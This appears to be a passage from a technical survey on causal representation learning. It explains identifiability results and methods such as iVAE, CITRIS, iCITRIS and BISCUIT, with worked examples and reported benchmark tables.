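A hidden variable that is already known can serve as the label. Kim, Nam and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where fixing the angle of one joint can make the movements on either side of it independent. In the lamp scene, a known sensor reading would separate the lamp from the buzzer. Conditioning on a common effect of two variables makes them dependent, so the label must be chosen carefully. Their method uses a known causal graph to select the labels that split the remaining variables into the most independent groups, and recovers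 each group as a block. The known variable now also affects the pixels, so the subtraction in the iVAE proof no longer removes the stretching term. The method therefore requires a mixing function that preserves volume, which is hard to justify for a camera.

Recovery is also possible without an observed label. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) proves recovery up to an affine map even when the hidden variables depend on one another in unknown ways. Both recovered coordinates could therefore still mix the brightness and the reading.

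### From the theorem to a trained network

All these guarantees assume a perfect fit. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists four requirements for training to achieve what the iVAE theorem guarantees: a decoder flexible enough to represent any function, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, infinite data, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum of the ELBO. Real training meets none of them exactly. The usual encoder, for example, outputs a Gaussian with independent coordinates, while the true posterior under a nonlinear decoder is generally not Gaussian.

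Posterior collapse is a common training failure. In an ordinary VAE, the encoder returns the prior for every image, so the recovered variables contain no information about the data. Kim, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*, describe the equivalent for iVAE, in which q(z | x, u) equals p(z | u). The recovered variables then contain no information about the photograph beyond its session number. This minimises the KL term, and the decoder can still produce an average image for each session. They prove that, under two conditions on the reconstruction error, some collapsed solution has a better training loss than a given iVAE when the observation noise is large enough.

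An identifiable model can still have uninformative hidden variables. The iVAE theorem concerns whether the distribution of the data determines the model's parameters, not whether a single image determines its own hidden values once those parameters are fixed. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) connects posterior collapse, in which hidden variables become uninformative, to a failure to determine the hidden values, and concludes that collapse is not specific to neural networks or to training with a lower bound.

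The remedy proposed by Kim, Liu and Wei, called CI-iVAE, mixes the usual encoder with one that sees only the image. An encoder without access to the label cannot copy a prior that depends on it. For each data point, the method chooses the mixture that gives the tightest bound, at roughly twice the computing cost. The researchers compared the two methods on three artificial datasets, named after the shapes of their hidden distributions, with 20 runs each:

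| Dataset | Mean correlation, iVAE | Mean correlation, CI-iVAE | Log-likelihood, iVAE | Log-likelihood, CI-iVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.74 | 0.89 | −131.8 | −111.3 |
| Quadratic | 0.55 | 0.85 | −105.4 | −101.0 |
| Two circles | 0.62 | 0.83 | −115.0 | −102.9 |

iVAE and CI-iVAE used the same architecture and could represent the same distributions, so CI-iVAE's higher log-likelihoods (closer to zero) mean that ordinary iVAE training missed a better-fitting model. This points to a problem with training rather than with the theorem, although CI-iVAE also fell well short of perfect recovery.

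The difference was larger on brain scans from a study of American adolescents, where the labels were age, sex, puberty level and a score for behavioural problems. Kim, Liu and Wei computed each representation from the scan alone and trained a classifier to predict sex from it. The error rate was 47.9% with iVAE, close to guessing if the sexes were about equally common, compared with 8.6% with CI-iVAE and 10.5% with the raw measurements. But sex was one of the labels used in training, so a low error rate shows that the representation kept information about the label. Nobody knows the true variables behind the scans, so the test cannot show whether CI-iVAE recovered them.

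## How do CITRIS and its successors use interventions over time?

A single video can contain many interventions. Suppose a robot occasionally dims the lamp or moves the sensor's needle while a camera is running. Each pair of consecutive frames then shows the scene before and after a possible change. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) used such recordings to recover variables that influence each other over time. The name stands for "causal identifiability from temporal intervened sequences".

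### The data and the assumptions

The learner receives triples (x^t, x^{t+1}, I^{t+1}) of two consecutive frames and a record of the intervention targets. The record has one entry per causal variable, which is 1 if somebody intervened on that variable in the second frame and 0 otherwise. For the lamp and sensor, (0, 1) means the robot moved the needle and left the lamp alone. The record doesn't include the needle's new reading. The variables the robot leaves alone also change between the two frames, so the frames are not a counterfactual pair.

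CITRIS rests on the following assumptions:

- Each variable depends only on the variables in the previous frame, its own intervention target and independent noise. Such a process is called first-order Markov.
- The process is stationary, so the graph and the mechanisms stay the same throughout the recording.
- No variable affects another within the same frame.
- The mixing function is bijective, so each frame determines the value of every causal variable, along with any noise in the image.
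- The learner knows the targets of the interventions but not the values they produce.

The interventions can be soft or perfect, and they can be correlated, for example because the robot often dims the lamp and moves the needle together. A causal variable may have several dimensions, so an object's position can count as one variable with three coordinates.

Whether effects occur within a frame depends partly on the camera's frame rate. If a light sensor takes about as long to respond as the time between frames, its reading depends on the previous frame's brightness, as CITRIS requires. If the sensor responds faster, the brightness and the reading change in the same frame, which violates this requirement.

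### Interventions that always come together

Suppose the robot only ever intervenes on two variables together, or never intervenes on either. Lippe and colleagues prove that there are then systems in which nobody can separate the two variables. The proof uses the rotated Gaussians again. For example, let two variables follow

S1(next) = 0.9·S1 + noise

S2(next) = 0.5·S2 + noise

where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, to R1 and R2 as before, gives

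R1(next) = 0.7·R1 + 0.2·R2 + noise

R2(next) = 0.2·R1 + 0.7·R2 + noise

The rotated noise terms are also independent Gaussians with the same variance, so both descriptions fit the recording equally well. Time series can separate hidden variables that depend only on their own past. But CITRIS lets the variables influence each other over time, so the two extra arrows in the second description can account for the rotation.

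A joint intervention that draws both variables from independent standard Gaussians doesn't help, since that distribution looks the same after the rotation.

An intervention on S1 alone does help. Suppose the noise in both variables usually has variance 0.01, and the intervention draws S1 from a standard Gaussian while S2 changes as usual. Given the previous frame, R1 and R2 then each have a variance of about 0.5, and their correlation is 0.98. Both rotated variables changed, but according to the record the robot intervened on only one variable, so the learner can reject the rotated description.

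### A ball in two boxes

Even separate interventions may reveal only part of a variable. Lippe and colleagues illustrate this with a ball that moves along a line through two adjacent boxes, the left running from 0 to 1 and the right from 1 to 2. The ball drifts at random within its box, and only an intervention can move it to the other one. The intervention doesn't affect the ball's position within the box, so a ball at 0.3 ends up near 1.3.

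The position x is a single number, x = b + u, where b is the box, either 0 or 1, and u is the position within the box. The intervention changes b but not u. A learner who sees the intervention targets can therefore tell that b belongs to the variable the robot intervened on. She has no such evidence about u, which could equally be part of another variable or a variable of its own.

The definition of a minimal causal variable generalises this example. A split uses an invertible function to divide a causal variable into a part that may respond to the intervention and a part that does not. The second part must be independent of the intervention target given the variable's parents, and the two parts must be independent of each other given the parents and the target. At least one split always exists, because the first part can contain the whole variable. The minimal causal variable is the first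 part of whichever split puts the most information in the second part. Lippe and colleagues measure this information with the limiting density of discrete points, a version of entropy that, unlike the ordinary entropy of a continuous quantity, does not change with the quantity's units.

For the ball, the minimal causal variable is b. If the intervention instead placed the ball at a random point in either box, it would also affect u, and the minimal causal variable would be the whole position x. The variable a learner recovers therefore depends on which interventions the robot can perform, and this matters when naming it.

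The graph can change too. Suppose a variable has three dimensions with different parents, and a soft intervention affects only the first. The minimal causal variable then has only that dimension's parents.

Lippe and colleagues tested the example on 100,000 small images of a ball that could also move up and down. CITRIS separated the box from the ball's position within it almost perfectly, attributing only the box to the variable x.

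### The theorem

CITRIS learns a representation ẑ with more coordinates than it should need and assigns each coordinate to a block. With n causal variables there are n + 1 blocks. Blocks 1 to n correspond to the causal variables, and block 0 holds everything that no intervention affects, including image noise. The model predicts the next frame's representation with the prior

p(ẑ^{t+1} | ẑ^t, I^{t+1}) = ∏_{i=0}^{n} p(ẑ_i^{t+1} | ẑ^t, I_i^{t+1})

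where ẑ_i is block i and I_0 is always 0. Each block can depend on the whole previous frame but only on its own target. In iVAE, by contrast, every hidden variable can depend on the entire label. If the label consists of the previous frame and the targets, nothing in iVAE's prior ties a particular variable to a particular target.

The theorem concerns the model with the most information in block 0 among all models that maximise the likelihood of each frame given the previous frame and the targets. In that model, block i contains the minimal causal variable of z_i, up to an invertible function, provided that no other target determines I_i. In terms of the earlier classes, this is block-wise recovery with the order of the blocks known, because the targets label them.

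The proof has three steps. First, the true variables, placed in their own blocks, achieve the maximum likelihood. Second, every model that achieves it must put the part of z_i that responds to interventions in block i. If that part were in block j, the model would have to predict it from I_j, which doesn't always indicate when the robot intervened on z_i. The model would therefore have to assign some probability to a sudden jump in frames without one, which would make its predictions worse. Third, information that no intervention affects could go in any block without changing the likelihood, but putting as much information as possible in block 0 ensures that it goes there.

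The condition on the targets fails if the robot always intervenes on two variables together. It also fails if the robot intervenes on one exactly when it leaves the other alone, or if it never intervenes on one of them. The interventions don't have to come one at a time, however. For example, two kinds of intervention are enough for the lamp, the sensor and the buzzer from the previous section:

| Setting | Lamp | Sensor | Buzzer |
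|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First combination | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second combination | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For any two of the three variables, knowing whether the robot intervened on one doesn't always show whether it intervened on the other. More generally, each variable needs its own pattern of zeros and ones across the combinations, and the pattern can't be all zeros. With k combinations, 2^k − 1 such patterns are possible. For n variables, the smallest sufficient number of settings, counting "no intervention" as one, is therefore ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. Seven variables need four settings, compared with eight if the robot intervenes on one variable at a time. iVAE's theorem, which doesn't use intervention targets, needs at least n + 1 labels.

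### Training the network

The standard version of CITRIS is a variational autoencoder that uses the prior described above instead of a fixed one. Lippe and colleagues used 32 coordinates for rendered scenes and 16 for a video game.

The network learns during training which coordinates belong to which block, so users don't have to decide in advance how many coordinates each variable needs. Each coordinate starts with a probability for every block, and training samples an assignment from these probabilities. The assignments usually become almost certain as training goes on, and afterwards each coordinate goes to its most probable block. In one model of rendered scenes, the network gave seven coordinates to an object's rotation, six to its shape and two to its colour. The colour was an angle on a colour wheel, and the models always used at least two coordinates for such angles, encoding them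 as shifted sine waves.

Lippe and colleagues reduced the KL penalty on block 0, usually by 1%, to move information that no intervention affects into that block. Storing the information there then incurs a slightly smaller penalty than storing it anywhere else.

They also added a second, smaller network, the target classifier, which is trained to predict as many of the intervention targets as it can from the previous frame's representation and one block of the current one. The encoder and the assignment are trained to make block i informative about I_i, but to give no information about the other targets beyond what I_i already implies. For example, if the classifier can detect interventions on the lamp from the sensor block, training changes the encoder to remove that information.

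Autoencoders of this kind have trouble with small details because they have to balance accurate images against the KL penalty. Rotating a teapot by 180 degrees, for example, swaps the handle and the spout but changes relatively few pixels. The second version of CITRIS avoids this by separating the variables after the autoencoder is trained. Lippe and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder only to compress and rebuild the images. They then froze it and trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to turn its mixed code into separate blocks. Because the flow is invertible, no information is lost and the original decoder still works. Training the autoencoder doesn't require interventions, which could reduce the amount of interventional data needed.

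### Results on rendered scenes and Pong

Temporal Causal3DIdent is a sequence of computer-generated images of an object under a coloured spotlight. It has seven causal variables: the object's position, rotation, colour and shape, the spotlight's direction and colour, and the background colour. Most move towards a value that depends on the other variables, so they become strongly correlated. In every frame, each variable has a 10% chance of a perfect intervention, which replaces its value with a random one. Lippe and colleagues generated 150,000 images in which the object is always a teapot, and 250,000 in which it has one of seven shapes.

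Interventional Pong is based on the Atari game. Its variables are the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and direction, the positions of the two paddles, and the score. The interventions affected one variable at a time. Those on a paddle were soft, giving it a 50% chance of moving away from the ball instead of towards it as normal. There were no interventions on the score, so the theorem predicts that it will end up in block 0.

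The CITRIS paper compared its method with SlowVAE, a method for video that assumes independent hidden variables, and with a modified iVAE. This iVAE used the previous frame and the intervention targets as its label, but its encoder received only the current image.

The table shows three measures. The first is R², the share of a causal variable's variation that a small network can predict from the matching block, where 1 is perfect. The second is the highest R² between a block and any variable it should not contain, where 0 is best. Both are averages from test images in which the variables were independent, so that correlations between the variables could not hide mixing. The third is the error when Lippe and colleagues encoded two images, combined blocks from both, and decoded the result. This error is the distance between the variables in the new image and their intended values, on a scale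 where random guessing scores 1.

| Dataset | Method | R² with the right variable | Highest R² with a wrong variable | Error after combining images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | SlowVAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Teapot | Modified iVAE | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Teapot | CITRIS, standard | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Teapot | CITRIS, flow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Seven shapes | SlowVAE | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
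| Seven shapes | Modified iVAE | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Seven shapes | CITRIS, standard | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Seven shapes | CITRIS, flow | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Pong | SlowVAE | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Pong | Modified iVAE | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Pong | CITRIS, standard | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Pong | CITRIS, flow | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

CITRIS did better than SlowVAE and iVAE even though it had to learn which coordinates belong to which variable. SlowVAE and iVAE don't make this assignment, so Lippe and colleagues made it for them, using the true values to match each coordinate to the variable it correlated with most.

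The theorem explains only part of the improvement. Without the target classifier, standard CITRIS had an R² of only 0.79 on the teapot images, about the same as the modified iVAE, and a larger error after combining images (0.20). The theorem doesn't involve the classifier, because a model with the right prior and a perfect fit wouldn't need it. As with iVAE, the difficulty of training seems to matter about as much as identifiability.

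On the seven-shape images, the flow version outperformed the standard version mostly by recovering the object's rotation more accurately. The standard version had errors of 0.54 and 0.71 for the two rotation angles, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for the flow version. To separate rotation from shape, a model has to learn which way each kind of object faces by default. The standard version's pictures were also often too blurry to show the rotation.

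In Pong, CITRIS placed the score in block 0, as the theorem predicts. Lippe and colleagues ran a similar test on the rendered scenes by removing one variable's targets from the record. CITRIS moved that variable to block 0 and still separated the others well. They also replaced the independent interventions on the teapot scene's six variables with six settings, three of which affected two variables at once. Both versions of CITRIS did about as well as before, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.98.

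Every arrow in CITRIS's causal graph runs from one frame to the next, so the method only has to find which arrows exist, not which way they point. Lippe and colleagues did this after training, by removing connections in the prior that didn't improve its predictions. They recovered the teapot graph exactly, but their graph for the seven-shape scenes had one false arrow, from shape to rotation. This fits the earlier results, in which shape and rotation were the two variables the models separated least well.

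They also trained the flow on five shapes and tested it on the other two, a cow and a head. It achieved an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for the modified iVAE. The comparison favors the flow because its frozen autoencoder had already seen all seven shapes, whereas iVAE had never seen the cow or the head. Still, the result suggests that a flow trained on interventions with some objects can separate the variables for objects without interventional data.

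Lippe and colleagues designed both datasets to satisfy the assumptions. For example, a single frame of Pong doesn't show where the ball is heading, so the mixing function would not be invertible. They added an image channel that encoded the direction. They also left out the third rotation angle in the rendered scenes, because with three angles the same orientation can have more than one description. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS did not separate the true variables of a physical system built by other researchers.

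### Effects faster than the camera

A light bulb comes on almost as soon as somebody flips the switch, so a video usually shows both changes in the same frame. *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) extends CITRIS to such cases with a method called iCITRIS, for "instantaneous CITRIS".

The original CITRIS can fail when effects are this fast. If the sensor responds to the brightness at once and the robot's interventions on the sensor only make its error noisier, CITRIS would return the error instead of the reading, as iVAE does. The brightness and the error each respond only to their own intervention target, so they fit CITRIS's prior perfectly.

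Simply allowing arrows within a frame creates the opposite problem. Lippe and colleagues give the example of two variables, C1 and C2, that have no effect on each other. A model could replace C2 with C1 + C2, add an arrow from C1 to the new variable, and fit the images equally well. Soft interventions may not expose the mistake, because the false arrow can stay in place while the mechanism changes. Finding the variables and finding the graph therefore depend on each other.

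Stronger interventions break this circle. A partially perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes in the same frame, although the variable may still depend on the previous frame. For example, the robot could disconnect the sensor and let the needle drift from its last position. During an intervention on the second variable, that variable must be independent of the first. C2 meets this requirement, but C1 + C2 does not. Lippe and colleagues prove that without such interventions, one cannot in general recover a variable that may have causes in the same frame. Tinted glass over the fast sensor would not be enough, because it weakens the lamp's effect on the sensor but doesn't remove it. When no effects occur within a frame, every soft intervention counts as partially perfect, so the original setting is a special case.

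The prior in iCITRIS is like the one in CITRIS, except that each block can also depend on its parents in the current frame. The network learns the graph of these dependencies, which has no cycles, at the same time. The theorem applies to the model that, among those with the highest likelihood, has as much information as possible in block 0 and as few arrows as possible. This model recovers the minimal causal variables, up to an invertible function of each, and the arrows both within and between frames. The condition on the targets is the same as in CITRIS, so iCITRIS needs no more intervention settings, but the interventions must be stronger. Lippe and colleagues report that it accurately recovered the variables and the graph on three video datasets.

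### Actions with unknown targets

Both methods require a record of which variables each intervention affected. A robot usually keeps a log of its own movements, but the log may record that the arm moved left without recording that it pressed a button on the way. *BISCUIT* (2023) does not need a record of the affected variables. It assumes that each causal variable has two mechanisms, for example one for when the robot leaves it alone and one for when the robot interacts with it, and that an unknown binary variable determines which one applies. The *BISCUIT UAI Poster* gives the example of a collision, which switches an object from one kind of motion to another.

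Limiting each variable to two mechanisms can rule out mixtures. Suppose one action raises S1 by 1, another raises S2 by 1, and a third changes neither. The rotated variable R1 = (S1 − S2)/√2 rises by 0.71 after the first action, falls by 0.71 after the second, and stays the same after the third. It has three mechanisms, so a binary variable cannot indicate which one is active.

The method makes two main assumptions about the interactions. Each causal variable must have a distinct interaction pattern, meaning that no other variable responds to exactly the same actions. The mechanisms must also vary enough, either between the two states or over time. Models with additive Gaussian noise, a common choice in practice, are allowed if the mean changes over time. The counting argument for CITRIS applies here too. If one action affects nothing and every variable responds to at least one of the others,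 distinct patterns for n variables require at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions. Not knowing the targets doesn't raise this minimum, but it leaves the recovered variables unlabeled, so someone has to identify afterwards which one represents, for example, the lamp.

Like CITRIS, BISCUIT has two versions, a variational autoencoder and a flow on top of a frozen autoencoder. Both add small networks that learn the binary variables. According to its abstract, BISCUIT accurately identified causal variables on three datasets inspired by robotics and can scale to realistic simulated environments. It needs a less detailed record of interventions than CITRIS, but it assumes that a single binary variable can describe how interventions change each causal variable's behaviour. This assumption could fail for a dimmer with ten settings, for example, because each setting might change the lamp's behaviour in a different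 way.

The three methods differ mainly in what the experimenter has to provide:

| Method | Record of interventions | Effects within a frame | Type of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS | Targets known | Not allowed | Soft or perfect |
| iCITRIS | Targets known | Allowed | Must remove all causes in the same frame |
| BISCUIT | Only the agent's actions known | Not allowed | Switches a variable between two mechanisms |

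### Choosing interventions, or doing without them

All three methods learn from interventions that somebody else chose. Lippe and colleagues suggested in the CITRIS paper that a learner could choose its own, which might reduce the data it needs. For example, if two blocks still seemed mixed, it could intervene on one of their variables next. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026), a paper on learning causal structure from pixels, cites CITRIS, iCITRIS and BISCUIT alongside earlier research on how to choose interventions.

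In *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) study effects within a time step, like iCITRIS. They argue that existing solutions need either interventions on the hidden variables or a way of grouping the observations, and that both are generally difficult to obtain in the real world. This objection is strongest against iCITRIS, which needs interventions that override every cause in the same frame and a complete record of their targets. A programmer can arrange both in a simulator, where the variables are already known, but this is usually impossible for recordings of a brain or the weather, where the variables are unknown and recovering them would be most useful.

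## How many interventions are needed when there is no time order?

Many experiments don't record a system over time. In single-cell genomics, for example, measuring a cell usually destroys it, so a biologist has one batch of untreated cells and other batches in which CRISPR altered some gene, but no measurements of the same cell before and after the change. The equivalent for the lamp and sensor is a set of folders of unordered photographs, one folder for each change to the equipment.

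The number of datasets a learner needs depends mostly on what she assumes about how the causal variables produce the observations and how they affect each other. If either of these is simple enough, one perfect intervention per variable is enough. If both can be almost anything, the main theorems assume two per variable. In one restricted linear model, the number of datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

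### The main theorems

Paired images make the problem easier. *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) studies counterfactual pairs of images from before and after a perfect intervention. Several later theorems use separate datasets instead of pairs. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) assumes that both the causal model and the mixing are linear. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows nonlinear mixing but keeps the causal model linear, although its contrastive training method later failed on real images. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues, 2023) allows nonlinear causal models and soft interventions.

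Other results come from comparing the gradients of log-densities. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues began with linear mixing in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023). *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-Node Interventions* (2024) covers interventions that each affect several variables. Varıcı and colleagues also extended the approach to general mixing in 2024.

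In the table, a "general" mixing function is any smooth invertible one, and a "general" causal model puts no particular form on the mechanisms.

| Work | Causal model | Mixing function | Interventions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | General, with each variable an invertible function of its noise | General | Perfect, with paired images | Each variable, up to an invertible function |
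| Squires and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Linear | One perfect per variable | Each variable, up to scale |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | General | Polynomial | One per variable that fixes its value | Each variable, up to scale and shift |
| *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* | General, bounded variables | Polynomial | Perfect, and some soft ones | Linear mixtures that leave out some variables |
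| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | General | One perfect per variable | Each variable separately |
| Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues | Nonlinear | Polynomial | One soft per variable | Later papers disagree (see below) |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Nonlinear | Linear | One soft per variable | The graph, but some variables stay mixed with their parents |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Nonlinear | Linear | One perfect per variable | Each variable, up to scale |
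| *Unknown Multi-Node Interventions*, 2024 | General | Linear | Soft, on several variables at once | Each variable, mixed with its direct and indirect causes |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General, two variables | General | One perfect per variable | Each variable, up to an invertible function |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | General | Two perfect per variable, in known pairs | Each variable, up to an invertible function |
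| Varıcı and colleagues, 2024 | General | General | Two perfect per variable, pairs unknown | Each variable, up to an invertible function |

Most of these theorems also use a dataset without interventions, but von Kügelgen and colleagues' result for any number of variables doesn't need one.

### Fixing a value leaves a geometric trace

A do-intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* uses how this restricts the values the variables can take. In the untouched photographs, the pairs (Z1, Z2) form a tilted cloud. If somebody fixes the needle, Z2, at 1, all the pairs in the new folder lie on the line Z2 = 1. The learner can look for such a line without knowing which variable was fixed or at what value.

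The first step is to show that only affine encoders fit the data. The theorem assumes that every pixel is a polynomial in the causal variables and that the learner uses a decoder of the same degree. With a single variable z and degree two, the pixels are linear combinations of 1, z and z², and the decoder reconstructs them from 1, ẑ and ẑ². For the reconstruction to match every photograph, ẑ and ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must have the form az + c. With several variables, the same reasoning gives ẑ = Az + c.

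Each recovered coordinate now has the form αZ1 + βZ2 + γ. In the second step, the learner requires one of them to be constant throughout the new folder, where the data lie on the line Z2 = 1. On that line the coordinate equals αZ1 + β + γ, and the brightness Z1 still varies, so α must be zero. The coordinate is therefore βZ2 + γ, which is the reading up to scale and shift. With more variables, the same requirement forces the coefficients of all the others to zero, provided those variables can still vary in every direction within the folder. One do-intervention per variable is then enough to recover them all.

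The proof doesn't use the distribution of the variables and allows the graph to contain cycles. It doesn't strictly need an intervention either, because ordinary photographs in which the needle happens to point at 1 lie on the same line and would work equally well.

Other interventions can leave a weaker pattern in the data. Suppose the reading normally stays within 1 of the brightness, so the pairs of brightness and reading fill a slanted band. If a random number generator sets the needle anywhere between −2 and 2, the pairs fill a rectangle instead, because the range of the reading no longer depends on the brightness. A soft intervention can do the same if it weakens the lamp's influence enough for the needle to reach every position at every brightness. The learner then looks for coordinates whose joint range is a rectangle. This requires bounded variables, because a Gaussian reading can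 take any value with or without the intervention.

The guarantee in this case is only block-affine, so a recovered coordinate may combine several causal variables. The coordinate isolates a single variable if the intervention makes that variable's range independent of all the others. In their comparison table, Varıcı and colleagues credit the paper with full recovery from one soft intervention per bounded variable, which seems to describe this best case rather than the general theorem.

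The experiments used do-interventions on six or ten variables with polynomial mixing of degree two or three. With one intervention per variable, the mean correlation between true and recovered variables was 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 before the step that uses the interventions. With ten variables and degree three, the theorem's condition on the mixing requires at least 286 observed quantities. The experiment had 200, so the method worked slightly outside the theorem's assumptions.

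Pictures of two balls were harder, because their mixing function isn't polynomial. Fixing each coordinate at one value gave correlations of only 0.33 to 0.43. Using seven different values for each coordinate raised them to between 0.82 and 0.88, and nine values did no better. The paper proves that recovery becomes approximately correct in such cases with enough values, but this requires far more than one intervention per variable.

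### Gradients that reveal the target

The score-based approach also works for unbounded variables. It uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density. A causal model's log-density is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents. An intervention on one variable replaces only that variable's term, so the other terms cancel when the learner subtracts the log-densities of the two environments. The difference between the two scores can therefore be non-zero only in the coordinates of the target and its parents.

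For example, let Z1 be standard normal and let Z2 = Z1 + e, where e is also standard normal. Without constants, the log-density of the untouched scene is

log p(z) = −z1²/2 − (z2 − z1)²/2

If a random number generator drives the needle with an independent N(0, 1), it becomes

log q(z) = −z1²/2 − z2²/2

The difference log p − log q equals z1·z2 − z1²/2, and its gradient is

(z2 − z1, z1)

Both coordinates are non-zero, even though the intervention did not target the lamp. The intervention removed the term (z2 − z1)²/2, which contains the lamp's brightness because the lamp is the sensor's parent.

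Now compare two perfect interventions on the needle, one drawing from N(0, 1) and one from N(0, 4), where 4 is the variance. The lamp doesn't affect the needle in either folder. The difference is −z2²/2 + z2²/8 = −3z2²/8, and its gradient is

(0, −3z2/4)

Only the target's coordinate is non-zero.

The learner can use this difference because she can estimate it from the photographs. As in the iVAE proof, the term for how much the camera stretches space cancels, so a photograph has the same log-density ratio whichever coordinates describe the scene. The gradient, however, depends on the coordinates. With the rotated axes R1 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and R2 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2, the same pair of folders gives the gradient

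(3(R2 − R1)/8, −3(R2 − R1)/8)

Both entries are non-zero, so the learner can reject the rotation in favour of coordinates with a sparser gradient.

One pair of folders isolates only the reading, Z2. The coordinates (Z1 + Z2, Z2) also pass the test, since the ratio depends only on the second coordinate. A similar pair of interventions on the lamp rules these coordinates out, because the lamp's brightness, Z1, is the first coordinate minus the second, which makes the lamp's ratio depend on both. With one pair of interventions per variable, only encoders that separate all the variables pass every test.

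Comparing a single perfect intervention with the untouched scene is less informative. For example, the spurious solution (Z1, e) replaces the reading with the sensor's error. In these coordinates, the gradient of this comparison is (z1 + e, z1). It has two non-zero entries, as it does in the true variables, so counting them doesn't reveal the mistake. Comparing the two needle interventions does reveal it, because their ratio becomes −3(z1 + e)²/8, whose gradient has two non-zero entries instead of one. General theorems therefore require two perfect interventions per variable.

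### Pairs of perfect interventions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved the result for any number of variables. The learner must know which datasets form a pair, but not which variable each pair affects. With ten variables, the learner needs 20 datasets. The proof that the graph can be recovered also assumes faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly along different paths.

The two interventions in a pair must differ enough. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the ratio of their densities to rise everywhere or fall everywhere, as it does for two normal distributions that differ only in their means. The needle example just misses this condition, because its gradient −3z2/4 is zero at z2 = 0. Varıcı and colleagues allow such exceptions if they have probability zero. But if the paired distributions coincide over a range of values for two variables, a rival model can mix those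 variables within that range and still fit every dataset.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that a learner might know that two datasets share a target, without knowing which variable it is, because both come from the same experimental setup with different parameters, such as a random number generator with two settings. But Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this knowledge is stronger than it looks. If every intervention affects one variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to the names of the variables. Since hidden variables have no predefined names, the learner is missing very little information.

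Varıcı and colleagues removed this requirement. Their method uses two sets of datasets, each with one perfect intervention on every variable in an unknown order, and the learner doesn't need to know which datasets in the two sets target the same variable. But the method requires data collected without interventions as well, making 21 datasets for ten variables, and each variable's natural mechanism must differ from both of its replacements. The data without interventions make the faithfulness assumption unnecessary. Varıcı and colleagues also provide an algorithm that estimates the encoder from changes in the score, which they describe as the first with a correctness proof in such a general setting.

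Two interventions per variable are sufficient but may not always be necessary. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one perfect intervention on each, plus observational data. A wrong model in which the lamp's intervention acts on the sensor might still fit all three datasets, but they prove that this can happen only if the mechanisms are tuned to each other in a special way.

The condition uses the ratio of the sensor's new density to its usual density given the lamp. Some continuous function of this ratio must have a different average in the untouched data than in the data from an intervention on the lamp. In the running example, where the needle's new density is N(0, 1), the logarithm of the ratio averages −0.5 in the untouched data and −2 if an intervention raises the lamp's variance to 4, so the example meets the condition.

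They also tried three variables with one intervention each and a known causal order. In general, the likelihood identified the right intervention targets and the model approximately recovered the variables, although their theorem for three or more variables doesn't cover this case.

### What soft interventions leave mixed

In genomics, the available interventions are often soft. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which can change how a gene behaves without cutting it off from the genes that regulate it.

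The same ambiguity arose for iCITRIS, where a sum of two variables could stand in for one of them. Suppose the sensor follows Z2 = f(Z1) + e and a soft intervention changes f or the noise. If the learner replaces the reading with Z2 − c·Z1, the intervention still changes only one equation whatever the value of c, so she can't tell which value is right. As before, a perfect intervention would show her. When perfect interventions are available, Varici and colleagues use an extra statistical test, and with linear mixing one intervention per variable is enough.

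Whether the learner can still find the graph depends on f. If f is a straight line with slope a, choosing c = a removes the arrow from the untouched data. A soft intervention that changes only the noise won't bring it back. In terms of gradients, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 when Z2 = Z1 + e gives

(3(z2 − z1)/4, −3(z2 − z1)/4)

The two entries always sum to zero, so a linear change of coordinates can remove one of them, which gives the spurious solution (Z1, e). Squires and colleagues proved that one soft intervention per variable isn't enough to fully recover a linear causal model.

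If f is curved, no value of c removes the arrow, and the learner can detect the arrow under linear mixing. Varici and colleagues prove that soft interventions are then enough to recover the whole graph, provided no linear combination of the changing score coordinates hides the effect of an intervention. Two-layer neural networks with a full-rank first layer satisfy this condition.

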